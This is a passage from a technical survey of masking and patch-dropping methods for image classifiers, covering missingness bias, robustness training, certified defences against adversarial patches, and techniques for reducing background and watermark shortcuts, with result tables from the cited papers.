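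Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect directly in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and named it missingness bias. They blacked out 16-pixel patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. As they removed more patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted from a roughly even spread over the classes towards a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

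Two further measurements support this explanation. ResNet-50 changed its prediction quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which should have removed little evidence. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by their distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ViT-S with dropped tokens kept its prediction for longer, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

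Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. This made ResNet-50 much more stable when patches were missing but hardly changed ViT-S. The improvement shows that training on images with missing patches can remove missingness bias, but not that ResNet-50 learned to use more of the image.

The difference matters when a network relies on a shortcut. A network that recognises cartons only by their watermark could learn to ignore the blanks and classify almost every masked carton from the visible parts of the watermark, without learning anything about boxes. The same caution applies to the missing-patch results for PatchDropout and A²MIM.

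A fairer test would compare masking the suspected cue with masking an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. With mask size held equal, any difference in results would come from what the masks covered.

Missingness bias also weakens tests that check a saliency map by blacking out the most salient regions and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues computed explanations with LIME, which scores regions by switching them off, using eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with each other little more than random ones would. Blacking out the top regions changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate whether the regions came from its own explanation, came from another network's or were chosen at random. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, removing the top regions from its own explanation changed predictions clearly more often than removing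 the others.

### Aligning features with those of the clean image

Hiding parts of the input can also improve robustness to noise and blur, as input dropout did on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Transformers already tolerate some corruption. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin find them more robust than convolutional networks when natural corruption affects individual patches.

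Covering a patch completely disrupts a transformer's predictions more than corrupting it does. Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, give an example with RVT, a transformer designed for robustness. Adding strong noise to a tenth of the patches lowered its confidence in the correct class by only 2.5 points, while replacing the same patches with noise lowered it from 63.8% to 17.3%. RVT's accuracy on ImageNet also varied widely with the choice of patches, from about 60% to 75% across 100 random masks per image.

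Their training method, RSPC, therefore looks for the patches whose loss disturbs the network most. It trains a second, very small network, the corruption model, alongside the classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The corruption model scores every patch of an image x and selects the top 10%.
2. Random noise δ replaces the selected patches, which gives x̂ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ.
3. The classifier processes both images. With F_l(x) for the features after layer l of L, the alignment loss is L_align = (1/L) Σ_l ‖F_l(x) − F_l(x̂)‖².
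4. The classifier's weights change to lower L_ce(x) + λL_align, where L_ce is the cross-entropy on the clean image and λ is 0.005.
5. The corruption model's weights change in the opposite direction, to raise L_align.

For the corrupted image, the classifier is trained only to produce features similar to those of the clean image, without a label. In the published examples, the corruption model often covers an animal's face or eyes, much as salient masking does.

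| Network | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-C, corruption error | ImageNet-C without noise, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 79.2 → 79.5 | 14.6 → 16.5 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 58.9 → 57.5 |
| RVT-S | 81.9 → 82.2 | 25.7 → 27.9 | 49.4 → 48.4 | 51.6 → 50.4 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 → 82.8 | 28.5 → 32.1 | 46.8 → 45.7 | 49.8 → 48.5 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.2 | 39.6 → 41.1 | 46.1 → 44.5 | 48.1 → 46.8 |

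*Results without and with RSPC, from Guo and colleagues. Lower corruption error is better. FAN is another transformer designed for robustness.*

The gains on corrupted images are small but consistent. They are just as large without the noise corruptions, so they don't come only from having seen noise in training. On CIFAR-10, RSPC raised RVT-S's clean accuracy from 97.21% to 97.73% and its accuracy on corrupted images from 92.35% to 94.14%.

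The choice of patches matters more here than it did for clean accuracy in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments. For FAN-B-Hybrid, ordinary training on clean and occluded images lowered the corruption error from 46.1 to 45.8. Aligning features on random patches lowered it to 45.6. Aligning them on the patches selected by the corruption model lowered it to 44.5, so about two thirds of the total gain depends on the selection.

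The toy example with two cues suggests how this could affect a shortcut. Suppose training adds a penalty of λ times the squared change in the output when the mask hides whichever cue changes the output most. The penalty is then λ times the larger of a² and b², where a is the shortcut's weight and b the wider cue's. For λ below 0.45, the solution is a = 0.36/(0.36 + λ) and b = 0.8(1 − a), and the shortcut still dominates. From 0.45 upwards the two weights are equal, because if b grew larger than a, the mask would hide the wider cue instead. If the shortcut is reversed, the two cues then cancel out whenever the wider cue is right, and the model's prediction is a guess.

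The result is better if the wider cue is spread over 16 patches and the mask can hide only one of them. The mask then keeps hiding the shortcut, b overtakes a once λ exceeds 0.45, and the model is right 90% of the time when the shortcut is reversed. This λ isn't comparable with RSPC's 0.005, which multiplies distances between long feature vectors. A real network might behave the same way, but none of the benchmarks in the table reverses a local cue.

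### Training a network to give up on scrambled images

Masking teaches a network to keep its prediction when part of the image is missing. By contrast, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, train a network not to keep its prediction when the patches are still there but their arrangement no longer makes sense.

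Qin and colleagues altered images by shuffling the patches, rotating each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covering the centre of the image with patches from its border. People can seldom recognise the results, but a ViT-B/16 with a clean accuracy of 84.1% still classified 57.8% of images correctly after they were shuffled in 32-pixel squares. With 24-pixel squares, which don't line up with the model's own patches, it reached 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar convolutional network. The transformer must therefore get much of its evidence from the contents of individual patches.

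The evidence that remains after an image is shuffled works well for classifying ordinary test images but less well for other kinds. A transformer trained only on shuffled images reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet images, about five points below the standard model. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, it was 17 points below.

To discourage this reliance, Qin and colleagues add a second loss for the scrambled copy x̃ of each image. One version asks for equal probabilities p_c for all K classes:

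L_neg = −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x̃).

The other version, the L2 loss, pushes the network's probabilities for the scrambled image away from those for the intact one:

L_neg = −‖p(x) − p(x̃)‖.

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus λL_neg, with λ between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Scrambling and loss | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | Rotation, equal probabilities | 77.6 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 52.4 | 20.3 → 21.4 |
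| ImageNet with RandAugment | Rotation, L2 | 79.1 → 79.1 | 55.2 → 56.7 | 23.0 → 23.8 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, with RandAugment | Shuffling, L2 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 67.2 → 68.0 | 38.7 → 39.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent without and with negative augmentation, from Qin and colleagues. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotation and contrast to training images.*

As with RSPC, corrupted accuracy rises by about one point and clean accuracy barely changes. The gain on ImageNet-C shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.8 as the baseline gets stronger. The gain is probably real, because the standard deviation over four runs was at most 0.2 points for every figure in the last row. On CIFAR-100, shuffling with equal probabilities raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 92.6% and corrupted accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%.

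Negative augmentation could in principle weaken a shortcut that masking misses. A small watermark often survives shuffling, as does a colour tint over the whole image, and training penalizes a network that answers "carton" for a shuffled image with the watermark. But the network can avoid the penalty more easily by detecting the broken edges between patches, giving equal probabilities whenever it finds them, and still using the watermark in intact images. Accuracy on scrambled images fell to nearly chance after training, which could happen whether the network stopped using such shortcuts or only learned to detect the broken edges. More encouragingly, in a separate test on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the network followed the texture 66.5% of the time, down from 71.7%.

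### Why tolerance of occlusion doesn't stop an attack

An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make the classifier fail. The attacker can print the patch and place it in a real scene, which makes it more practical than an attack that changes every pixel.

Tests with random occlusion measure average performance when patches are replaced with a harmless fill, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. In a hypothetical network that adds up contributions from 196 patches, each patch adds 0.1 to the correct class's lead over its rivals. Removing half of the patches leaves a lead of 9.8, so the prediction is still correct. If all the patches are visible but an attacker changes one so that it contributes −25, the other 195 add 19.5, the lead becomes 19.5 − 25 = −5.5, and the prediction is wrong. Training with blank patches limits how much the network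 can lose when a patch contributes nothing, but not how much a visible patch can contribute against the correct class.

Attention doesn't impose such a limit either. A token with an attention score of 10 receives 99% of the attention if the other 196 tokens have scores of zero. In Guo and colleagues' example, noise in a tenth of the patches lowered RVT's confidence from 63.8% to 17.3%, and optimised changes to the same patches lowered it to 3.1%.

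Naseer and colleagues found that transformers resisted adversarial patches better than ResNet-50, so a model can be robust to both missing and adversarial patches. But robustness to missing patches does not guarantee robustness to adversarial ones. Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT models on images with altered textures, which made the models rely more on shape. These models tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, but they were much more vulnerable to adversarial patches than DeiT models trained on ordinary photographs.

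### Masking at test time

A defender who doesn't know where an adversarial patch is can still cover it by trying enough masks. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses this idea to guarantee that, for certain images, no patch up to a given size can change the classifier's answer. It works with any classifier.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for a 224-pixel image and a square patch covering 3% of it, or about 39 by 39 pixels. Nine square masks, each 100 pixels wide, are enough to cover every possible patch position. Along each side of the image, the masks start at pixels 0, 62 and 124. They cover patches that start at pixels 0 to 61, 62 to 123, and 124 to 185, the last position where the patch fits.

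The classifier then works in two rounds:

1. Apply each of the nine masks separately and classify the results. If all nine predictions agree, output that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the differing prediction stays the same throughout, output it.
3. If no differing prediction passes this test, output the majority's class.

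An image is certified if the classifier predicts the correct class y under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. The procedure then outputs y no matter what the patch contains. To see why, let m* be a mask that covers the patch completely.

- With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the prediction is y, and it remains y under every second mask.
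- If all nine predictions agree, they must therefore agree on y.
- A mask that gives a wrong class can't pass the second round, because adding m* covers the patch and changes the prediction to y.
- If y is in the minority, m* passes the second round and the output is y. If y is the majority, no other class passes and the output is again y.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images with this property, is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the assumed limits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. The guarantee covers one patch of at most the assumed size.

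Training on masked images helps here because two masks 100 pixels wide can hide 40% of the image, and the classifier has to be right for all 45 distinct combinations. *PatchCleanser* therefore fine-tunes the classifier with Cutout, placing two 128-pixel squares at random. Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained this way still failed on some masked images in which the object was recognisable. Their alternative, Greedy Cutout, finds a difficult pair of masks for each training image. It tries all nine masks, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, then tries adding each of the other eight. This takes 17 runs of the network instead of 45.

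With the nine large masks, Greedy Cutout raised ViT-B's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 57.7% against a patch covering 3% of the image. The paper also reports a rise from 58.1% to 62.3%, presumably with a finer set of 36 masks, each 69 pixels wide. Smaller masks hide less of the object but require running the network many more times. Some images can't be certified however the network is trained, because two masks together hide the whole object. Greedy Cutout is likely to choose these masks in training, which may lead the network to rely on the background.

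Certification also protects against some shortcuts. If an image is certified and its watermark fits inside the assumed patch size, the two-round procedure still gives the correct class when the watermark is missing or reversed, because an attacker could make either change with a patch. Accuracy on randomly masked images cannot support such a strong guarantee. The guarantee applies only to certified images and to the complete procedure, not to the classifier alone, and the network may still rely on a misleading background that no pair of masks can cover.

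*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses voting to certify that a patch cannot change a prediction. The model classifies many copies of the image, each with all but one narrow strip hidden, and the class with the most votes wins. On CIFAR-10, the best strips were 4 pixels wide. A 32-pixel-wide image has 32 such strips if they wrap around the edge, and a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. The patch can switch at most eight votes from the correct class to another, reducing the lead by up to 16, so it cannot change the prediction if the lead is more than 16 votes.

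This method needs much less computation with token dropping, because the transformer can skip every fully hidden patch. In a 224-pixel image, for example, a strip 16 pixels wide touches at most two of the 14 columns of patches, which leaves at most 28 of the 196 tokens. The network must also be trained on strips, which is an extreme form of masking. No small region can then decide the outcome, even though each vote depends on one.

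### Dropping patches in adversarial training

Adversarial training defends against a different attack, in which every pixel changes by a small amount. It computes such a change for each training image to raise the loss, then trains on the changed image. This takes a lot of computation for transformers, so Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, tried to reduce it by dropping tokens.

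Dropping 40% of the input patches at random made adversarial training faster and more stable, but much less effective. Wu and colleagues argue that the training needs a strong attack, which requires accurate gradients, and that random dropping makes the gradients less accurate. Their method, AGAT, instead drops the tokens that receive the least attention. It removes 10% of the remaining tokens after each layer of a 12-layer model, so the last layer processes 31% of the original tokens.

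| Network | No dropping | Random patches | Least attended tokens (AGAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 69.1 / 48.3 (20 hours) | 61.1 / 31.2 (13 hours) | 69.6 / 48.5 (13 hours) |
| ViT-Small | 71.4 / 49.4 (47 hours) | 63.6 / 33.3 (33 hours) | 70.6 / 48.9 (32 hours) |
| ViT-Base | 70.3 / 50.1 (86 hours) | 65.8 / 36.8 (55 hours) | 70.4 / 51.1 (56 hours) |

*Clean accuracy / accuracy under attack on ImageNet in per cent, with training time, from Wu and colleagues. The attack changes each colour value by at most 2/255.*

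AGAT matches full adversarial training in about two thirds of the time, while random dropping lowers accuracy under attack by 13 to 17 points. The choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference. Random dropping removes patches before the first layer, whereas AGAT processes the entire image in the first layer and removes tokens gradually. Dropping random tokens on AGAT's schedule would separate the two effects.

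The images of dropped tokens show that AGAT mostly removes background and keeps the main object. This suits its purpose, but salient masking does the opposite. Like pruning tokens for speed, AGAT would probably keep a watermark that the network relies on.

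## When the wider image is itself misleading

Hiding a region makes a network learn from the rest of the image, which helps only if the rest is good evidence. If most waterbirds in the training set are on water, the network can still lower its loss when the bird is hidden by learning to predict "waterbird" from the water. It then relies on the water as well as the bird's appearance, although only the appearance is still a useful cue when a waterbird is on land.

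The toy example with two cues shows this if the cues swap roles, so that the object always matches the label and the background matches it 90% of the time. Standard training puts all the weight on the object. If the second copy hides the object but keeps the label, joint training gives the background slightly more weight than the object.

| Training | Weights (object, background) | Ordinary images | Object hidden | Background reversed |
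|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 0) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Joint, object hidden in second copy | (0.53, 0.59) | 90% | 90% | 0% |

*Accuracy in the toy example when the hidden cue is the object.*

The same numbers also support masking. When something covers the object, the network that has learned the background is right 90% of the time, while the standard one performs at chance. Some background is also legitimate evidence, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* gives the examples of a branch for "lorikeet" and water for "duck". Wider evidence therefore helps when the object is hard to see but hurts when the background points to the wrong class.

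Both effects appear in results on real images. When the object was missing, AttMask's features gave 40.6% accuracy, against 34.9% for features from random masking. MaskTune outperformed standard training on Waterbirds and the Background Challenge in its original tests, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

### How much the background gives away

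Hiding the object can teach a network to use the background only if the background predicts the class. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measures this in trained ImageNet networks. The method applies the final linear layer at every position of the last feature map instead of to the average, as class activation maps do, so each position has its own scores for all 1,000 classes. Karjauv covers everything inside the object's bounding boxes and counts the images in which the correct class still scores highest in at least one position outside them.

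| Network | Whole image | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 90.3 | 37.9 |

*Share of ImageNet images, in per cent, with the correct class on top at one or more background positions, from Karjauv.*

Covering the object lowered this share in all five networks, most of all in Swin and MaxViT, where attention carries information from the object to background positions. At least one position still predicted the correct class from context alone in a quarter to more than a third of the images. Requiring only one correct position is a lenient test, but the result suggests that a network that can't see the object can still learn a lot from ImageNet backgrounds.

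For some classes, covering the object made the convolutional networks predict the correct class at more background positions. In a photograph of a garden spider, the prediction at some positions on the web switched from "spider web" to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. Karjauv then removed the spider with an image generator. The predictions at the web positions stayed "spider web" until the same mask covered the spot where the spider had been. The mask therefore seems to cause at least part of the switch, much like missingness bias, though Karjauv leaves the explanation open.

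The background can also cause errors by outweighing the object, since the final score is an average over all positions. On ImageNet-A, MaxViT classified only 23.3% of the images correctly, but the correct class scored highest at one or more positions in 56.9%. Karjauv takes this as a sign that averaging dilutes local evidence. The comparison favors the position scores, because the network has many chances to be right on each image. But if averaging does dilute local evidence, finding evidence at more positions would help only where those positions show the object.

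### Hiding the object without keeping the label

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* hides objects but doesn't train the network to name them afterwards. It addresses a problem with fine-tuning CLIP. Without fine-tuning, CLIP ViT-B/32 reaches 63.4% on ImageNet and averages 48.7% on five shifted test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy to 75.9% but lowers the average on the shifted sets to 44.2%, perhaps because the network picks up background cues from the ImageNet training images.

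The method keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder and trains a second copy as follows:

1. Compute a class activation map for the training image and split the patches at a threshold.
2. Hide the patches above the threshold (an object mask) or those below it (a context mask). Random masks serve as a comparison.
3. Leave the gaps empty, fill them with patches from the same positions in one other image, or fill each gap from a different image.
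4. Run both encoders on the altered image and penalise the difference between their features.

With x for the intact image, x′ for the altered one, f for the encoder in training, f̂ for the frozen encoder and g for the classification layer, the loss is

ℓ(g(f(x)), y) + 30 · MSE(f̂(x′), f(x′)),

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The label y applies only to the intact image. If the mask removes a butterfly and leaves a flower, the target is whatever the original CLIP encoder computes for a flower without a butterfly. The network gets no reward for turning the flower into evidence for the butterfly.

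In the toy example, suppose the frozen model uses only the object. Its output is zero when the object is hidden, so the second copy now pulls the background's weight towards zero, and training ends at (1, 0) instead of (0.53, 0.59). The target therefore protects against new background cues, but it passes on most of the old ones. If the frozen model gives the background a weight of t, the new model ends up with t/1.36, or about three quarters of t.

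Filling the gaps matters because the penalty affects training only when the two encoders disagree. A context mask leaves the object visible, so both encoders may recognise it and agree. Filling the masked area with a different background makes them disagree if the network being trained has come to rely on backgrounds. Object masks also need filling because they are incomplete. At a threshold of 0.5 they covered 33% of the object on average, and at 0.3 they covered 65% of the object and 39% of the whole image.

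| Mask | Gaps filled from | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | – | 63.4 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 31.4 | 48.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned as usual | – | 75.9 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| No mask, features matched | – | 76.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| Random | Nothing | 77.5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
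| Context | Nothing | 77.8 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 45.6 | 45.9 | 30.0 | 51.1 |
| Object | Nothing | 77.7 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 51.9 |
| Random | One image | 77.6 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 52.7 |
| Context | One image | 77.2 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 |
| Object | One image | 77.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| Random | Several images | 78.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 51.9 |
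| Context | Several images | 78.2 | 67.4 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 30.0 | 51.1 |
| Object | Several images | 77.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 52.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over three runs, from* *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning**. V2 is a newly collected ImageNet test set; R, Sketch and A are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.*

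Most of the benefit comes from matching features rather than from masking. Without any mask, matching raises the shifted average by 7.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and the best mask adds another 1.8. Object masks beat the other two kinds however the gaps are filled, but when the gaps are filled with patches from one other image, the advantage over random masks is only 0.4 points, and only 0.2 on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds.

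WiSE-FT, a simpler method, performs nearly as well as the masking method. It averages the weights of the original and the fine-tuned CLIP, without using masks, and reaches 76.6% on ImageNet and 52.4% on the shifted sets. With the larger ViT-B/16, it averages 63.0% on the shifted sets, compared with 63.3% for the masking method. Both methods need only ordinary class labels for the new task, but they depend on a pre-trained model that is already robust.

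### Hiding the background

The more direct remedy is to hide the background and keep the object. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer to choose the patches and a second to classify them.

The first transformer sees the whole image, because context can help to find the object. It assigns every token to one of K object parts or to the background, and it learns these parts from class labels together with general assumptions about how parts look. The second transformer sees only the tokens assigned to a part. If sᵢ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for a hidden one, each attention score becomes

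q(i)·k(j)/√d + M(i, j),

where M(i, j) is minus infinity if sᵢ or sⱼ is 0, and zero otherwise. DropKey uses the same device with a separate mask for each token, but here every layer excludes the same tokens, so the second transformer can't use their content at all.

Many earlier methods apply the mask to the final features, after attention has already mixed the background into the object's tokens. Aniraj and colleagues show the effect of this on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, by training on the original photographs and testing on the same birds with misleading backgrounds.

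| Method | Original backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 89.2 | 76.6 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| Learned parts, mask on final features | 89.1 | 76.0 |
| Learned parts, two stages | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| Supervised object masks, on final features | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| Supervised object masks, on the input | 91.4 | 88.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent on CUB, from Aniraj and colleagues. The learned parts use K = 4.*

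Even masks from a supervised segmentation model help little when applied after the last layer, but they add 14 points when applied to the input. The two-stage network comes within three points of that result without using any object masks in training. Fine-tuning DINOv2 in the usual way gains 2.4 points on the original backgrounds and loses 8.2 on the misleading ones, as expected if the model learned the backgrounds.

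On the Background Challenge, replacing a background from the same class with a random one lowered the two-stage network's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2 alone. In MetaShift's training photographs, dogs are mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors, but all the test photographs are indoors. Worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 88.6% with both stages and 75.5% with only the first.

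That result depends heavily on the number of parts. With eight parts instead of four, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell to 78.8% because one part had come to represent indoor furnishings. Users can inspect the parts and switch one off without retraining. Doing so raised accuracy to 81.7%, and also dropping tokens that fit their part poorly raised it to 83.0%. Together, the two repairs recovered less than half of the loss, and the user must either recognise the bad part or have validation data that expose it.

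The guarantee is also incomplete, because although the second transformer can't see the background, the first one can, and the pattern of patches it selects could in principle reveal the class to the second. Aniraj and colleagues describe this failure in earlier two-stage methods and use the assumptions about parts to discourage it. Without those assumptions, accuracy on bird images with misleading backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 80.2%.

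Hiding the background removes a small shortcut only if the shortcut lies outside the selected area. The two-stage network was also tested on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the shortcut is the drainage tube that doctors insert as treatment. On the worst group, it reached an AUC of 65.9%, against 54.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned transformer. Switching off a part that covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear, and dropping poorly fitting tokens raised this to 69.0% but lowered the average AUC from 92.1% to 91.1%. Training with segmentation labels did better on the worst group, reaching 82.0%. For a 224-pixel image with an object that fills 30% of it, the two stages take about 30% more computation than a single transformer.

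### Steering a network towards the object

Two methods from 2026 leave the whole image visible and penalise the network for looking in the wrong place. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (CFT) first asks a language model for the typical features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model then finds these features in the training images, and their combined area forms a mask S. During fine-tuning, a relevance map Φ estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much each patch contributed to the prediction. Two terms pull this map towards the mask:

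L_in = −(average of log Φ over patches inside S)

L_out = −(average of log(1 − Φ) over patches outside S).

A third term keeps the network's predictions stable by using its own predicted class as the label. Fine-tuning needs only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, but choosing the concepts takes 30 images per class, or 15,000. The fine-tuning images don't need hand-drawn masks, but the method relies on a segmentation model already trained to match words to image regions.

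| ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.53 | 16.09 | 35.12 | 33.81 |
| Whole-object masks | 80.25 | 24.12 | 41.70 | 35.95 |
| Concept masks (CFT) | 82.57 | 26.05 | 42.29 | 36.69 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from* *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning**.*

Whole-object masks give most of the gain on the shifted sets. Concepts mainly help preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The extra 1.9 points they give on ImageNet-A are uncertain, since the paper's figure for CFT with ViT-B on this set varies from 24.11% to 27.82% between experiments. In the paper's main comparison, four very different networks all score between 27.7% and 27.9% on ImageNet-A after CFT, which is surprising because their clean accuracies range from 81% to 87%.

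Nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-A seems to come from suppressing the background. Removing L_out, which does this, lowered accuracy from 24.11% to 19.14%, while removing L_in hardly changed it (24.10%). Accuracy rose about as much for classes absent from the fine-tuning images as for those present, so the network hasn't just memorised where to look for particular objects. The seven-point gain on ObjectNet is better evidence that the network no longer relies on the background than the tidier relevance maps, which don't prove it.

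Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, apply a similar idea to robots. The networks they fine-tune turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small additional network predicts a mask w of the parts of the scene that matter for the task, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it should pick up. With ā for the attention that the robot's network gives to each image token, the extra loss is

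‖ā/Σā − w/Σw‖².

This loss often conflicts with learning the movements. When its gradient points against the gradient of the main loss, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting component. They did so in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without this correction.

A robot arm attempted five tasks, including furniture assembly and cloth folding, 30 times each. In familiar scenes, it succeeded in 90 of 150 attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and in 103 with the extra loss. With distractions such as unused furniture parts or unfamiliar socks on the table, successes rose from 40 to 80. In simulation, the same network's average success rate over eight tasks with distracting objects rose from 41% to 71%.

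The robot experiments test distraction by new objects but not by a background that points to the wrong action. The method also needs more human input than the other methods here, because people must mark the relevant regions in selected frames of each training video. Software then extends the marks to the remaining frames. The mask network isn't needed after fine-tuning, but a penalty on attention, unlike hard masking, doesn't prevent the background from influencing the result.

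### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A network can rely on a watermark, a background and a texture at once. Aniraj and colleagues note that a remedy for one cue can increase reliance on another. They cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma: Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others*, in which Li, Evtimov and colleagues describe the watermark on the cartons.

Masking only one misleading cue can leave the network relying on another. If training hides the carton's watermark, the network may rely on the warehouse in the background instead. Hiding the warehouse leaves the watermark visible, because it is printed across the carton. CFT's concept masks would probably leave it visible too, since it lies on the cardboard sides they are meant to preserve.

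### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Besides the coloured line in the corner, Dagaev and colleagues tested a global shortcut, which they compare to a slight distortion from a camera lens. They generated one fixed pattern of faint random noise for each of two CIFAR-10 classes and added it to 30% of that class's training images. People can barely see the pattern, but every patch contains a piece of it.

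Masking penalises reliance on a local shortcut when the mask covers all of it. A global shortcut spreads across the whole image, so no mask can cover all of it without also hiding the object.

A rough calculation shows how little masking weakens the noise pattern. Suppose the photograph's colour values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise pattern has a standard deviation of 0.05. If D values are visible, the best possible detector confuses the two patterns with probability

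Φ(−0.05 √(2D) / (2 × 0.25)),

where Φ is here the cumulative normal distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With only a tenth of them visible, the error is still below 1%. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, which should make faint pixel-level noise even easier to detect.

Random masking can increase a network's reliance on a global shortcut. In the earlier variant of the toy example with one cue spread over 16 patches, dropping half of the inputs favoured that cue over the local one. This was useful when the local cue was the shortcut. But if the local cue is the object and the spread-out cue is a colour tint, the same training makes the network rely on the tint, which it would not have done under standard training.

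Texture can be a global shortcut as well. Dagaev and colleagues repainted Tiny ImageNet so that each of its 200 classes had its own artistic style. A network trained on these images scored 88.0% on repainted test images and 0.5% on ordinary ones, the rate expected from guessing.

Their remedy changes the weight of whole images instead of hiding parts of them. They first train a very small network, which can learn little beyond simple cues, and then multiply each image's loss in the main network by

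1 − p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the small network's probability for the correct class. Images that are easy because of a shortcut therefore count for less. These weights distinguished images with the shortcut from those without it 91.5% of the time for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise, so the location hardly mattered. Afterwards the main network was about equally accurate whether the cue was helpful, missing or reversed. The method needs training images without the shortcut, though, and here 70% had none. If every image carried the noise, reweighting them would leave the network with the same cue.

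### Matching the mask to the shortcut

The right mask depends on where the shortcut lies and on the target for the masked image.

| Training method | Mark beside the object | Mark on the object | Misleading background | Tint or noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide random regions, keep the label | If masks often cover the whole mark | If masks often cover the whole mark | No, and may strengthen it | No, and may strengthen it |
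| Hide the most salient region, keep the label | If the map finds the mark | If the map finds the mark and enough of the object stays visible | Partly if the map highlights the background; harmful if it highlights the object | No |
| Hide the object, match pre-trained features | If the pre-trained model ignores the mark | If the pre-trained model ignores the mark | If the pre-trained model ignores the background | Possibly, through the target and not the mask |
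| Hide the background, keep the label | If the selected area excludes the mark | No | Yes, if the selection is accurate | No |
| Steer relevance or attention to the object | Probably, but without a guarantee | No | Probably, but without a guarantee | No |

*Shortcuts that each method can be expected to address. Experiments have covered only some of these combinations.*
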